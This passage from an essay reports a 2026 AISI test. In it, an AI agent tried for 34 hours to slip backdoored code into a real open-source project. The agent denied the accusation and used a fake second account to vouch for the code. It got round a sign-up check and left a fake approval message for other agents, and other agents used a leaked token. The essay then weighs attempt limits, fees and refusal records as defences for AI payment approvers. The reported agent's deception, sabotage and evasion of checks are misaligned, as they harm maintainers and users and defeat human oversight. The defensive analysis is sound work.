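In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could break into a simulated network. The agents had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, wrongly concluded that a real open-source program was connected to the exercise. It proposed a change that combined a working bug fix with hidden malicious code. The change needed the maintainer's approval.

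The agent kept trying for 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). It went through three versions of the malicious code, replacing each one after somebody exposed it. When Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student, posted a public warning, the agent denied everything. It then used a second account, in the name of a German engineer, to write that the code was clean. According to a summary of the model's reasoning in AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes, the agent planned to post the endorsement a few minutes after its denial so that the two would look independent.

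Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to check his suspicion, then stood by the warning. The maintainer rejected the change "for security reasons".

The second account added no evidence, because the agent would have written the same endorsement whether or not the code was safe. A maintainer who only counted opinions would have found two against one. A fixed rule also obstructed the agent. GitHub, which hosts the program, runs automated checks on a newcomer's code only after a maintainer approves them, and the checks never ran.

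This is one sustained attempt in an unusual test, so it can't show how often maintainers would give in. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance. According to DHInsights, the agent stopped pressing people only when it reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text it could process.

### Limits, fees and memory

A buyer can limit how often a petitioner may ask. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success, a dishonest petitioner has a 1.5 per cent chance over three attempts. Auto mode stops after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. But the limit fails if the petitioner can reset the count with a new identity. In AISI's test, the agent failed GitHub's check for automated sign-ups, then switched to another connection where no check appeared. An agent can also use another agent's identity. In three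 other runs, agents found and used an access token that a different agent had leaked.

A payment gate should therefore count attempts per invoice, whoever sends them. It should count only requests with a valid credential, or an impostor could use up an honest supplier's attempts. Honest suppliers sometimes need several tries to supply a missing document, so a strict limit could still block them. A rule-based check can safely allow more attempts if its fields come from records the petitioner doesn't control.

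Charging a fee for each request can deter a genuine supplier without deterring an impostor. An impostor with a 0.5 per cent chance of stealing $40,000 gains $200 per attempt on average, so a fee of a few dollars won't stop him. For a genuine supplier that only wants the same sum thirty days early, success is worth about $200 at 6 per cent interest, and a 0.5 per cent chance of it is worth $1. The last message to Freysa cost about $450, which was worth paying for anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of winning the prize.

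The buyer can also have code store each refusal with the verified facts behind it. If the supplier asks again about the same purchase order and none of those facts has changed, the code repeats the refusal without consulting the model. The model then evaluates only the first of a hundred versions of the letter, so the chance of a false approval stays at 0.5 per cent. This doesn't help if the supplier has already found a successful wording elsewhere.

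Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations is riskier, because petitioners wrote part of them. The agent in AISI's test left a fake bot message for other AI agents to read, saying that the agent's change had been approved. Buyers could share a record of confirmed frauds and the wording used in them, without showing the model that wording. In the example with 1,000 gates, such a record would help only after somebody noticed a false payment, because until then the petitioner's failed attempts would look like ordinary refused requests.
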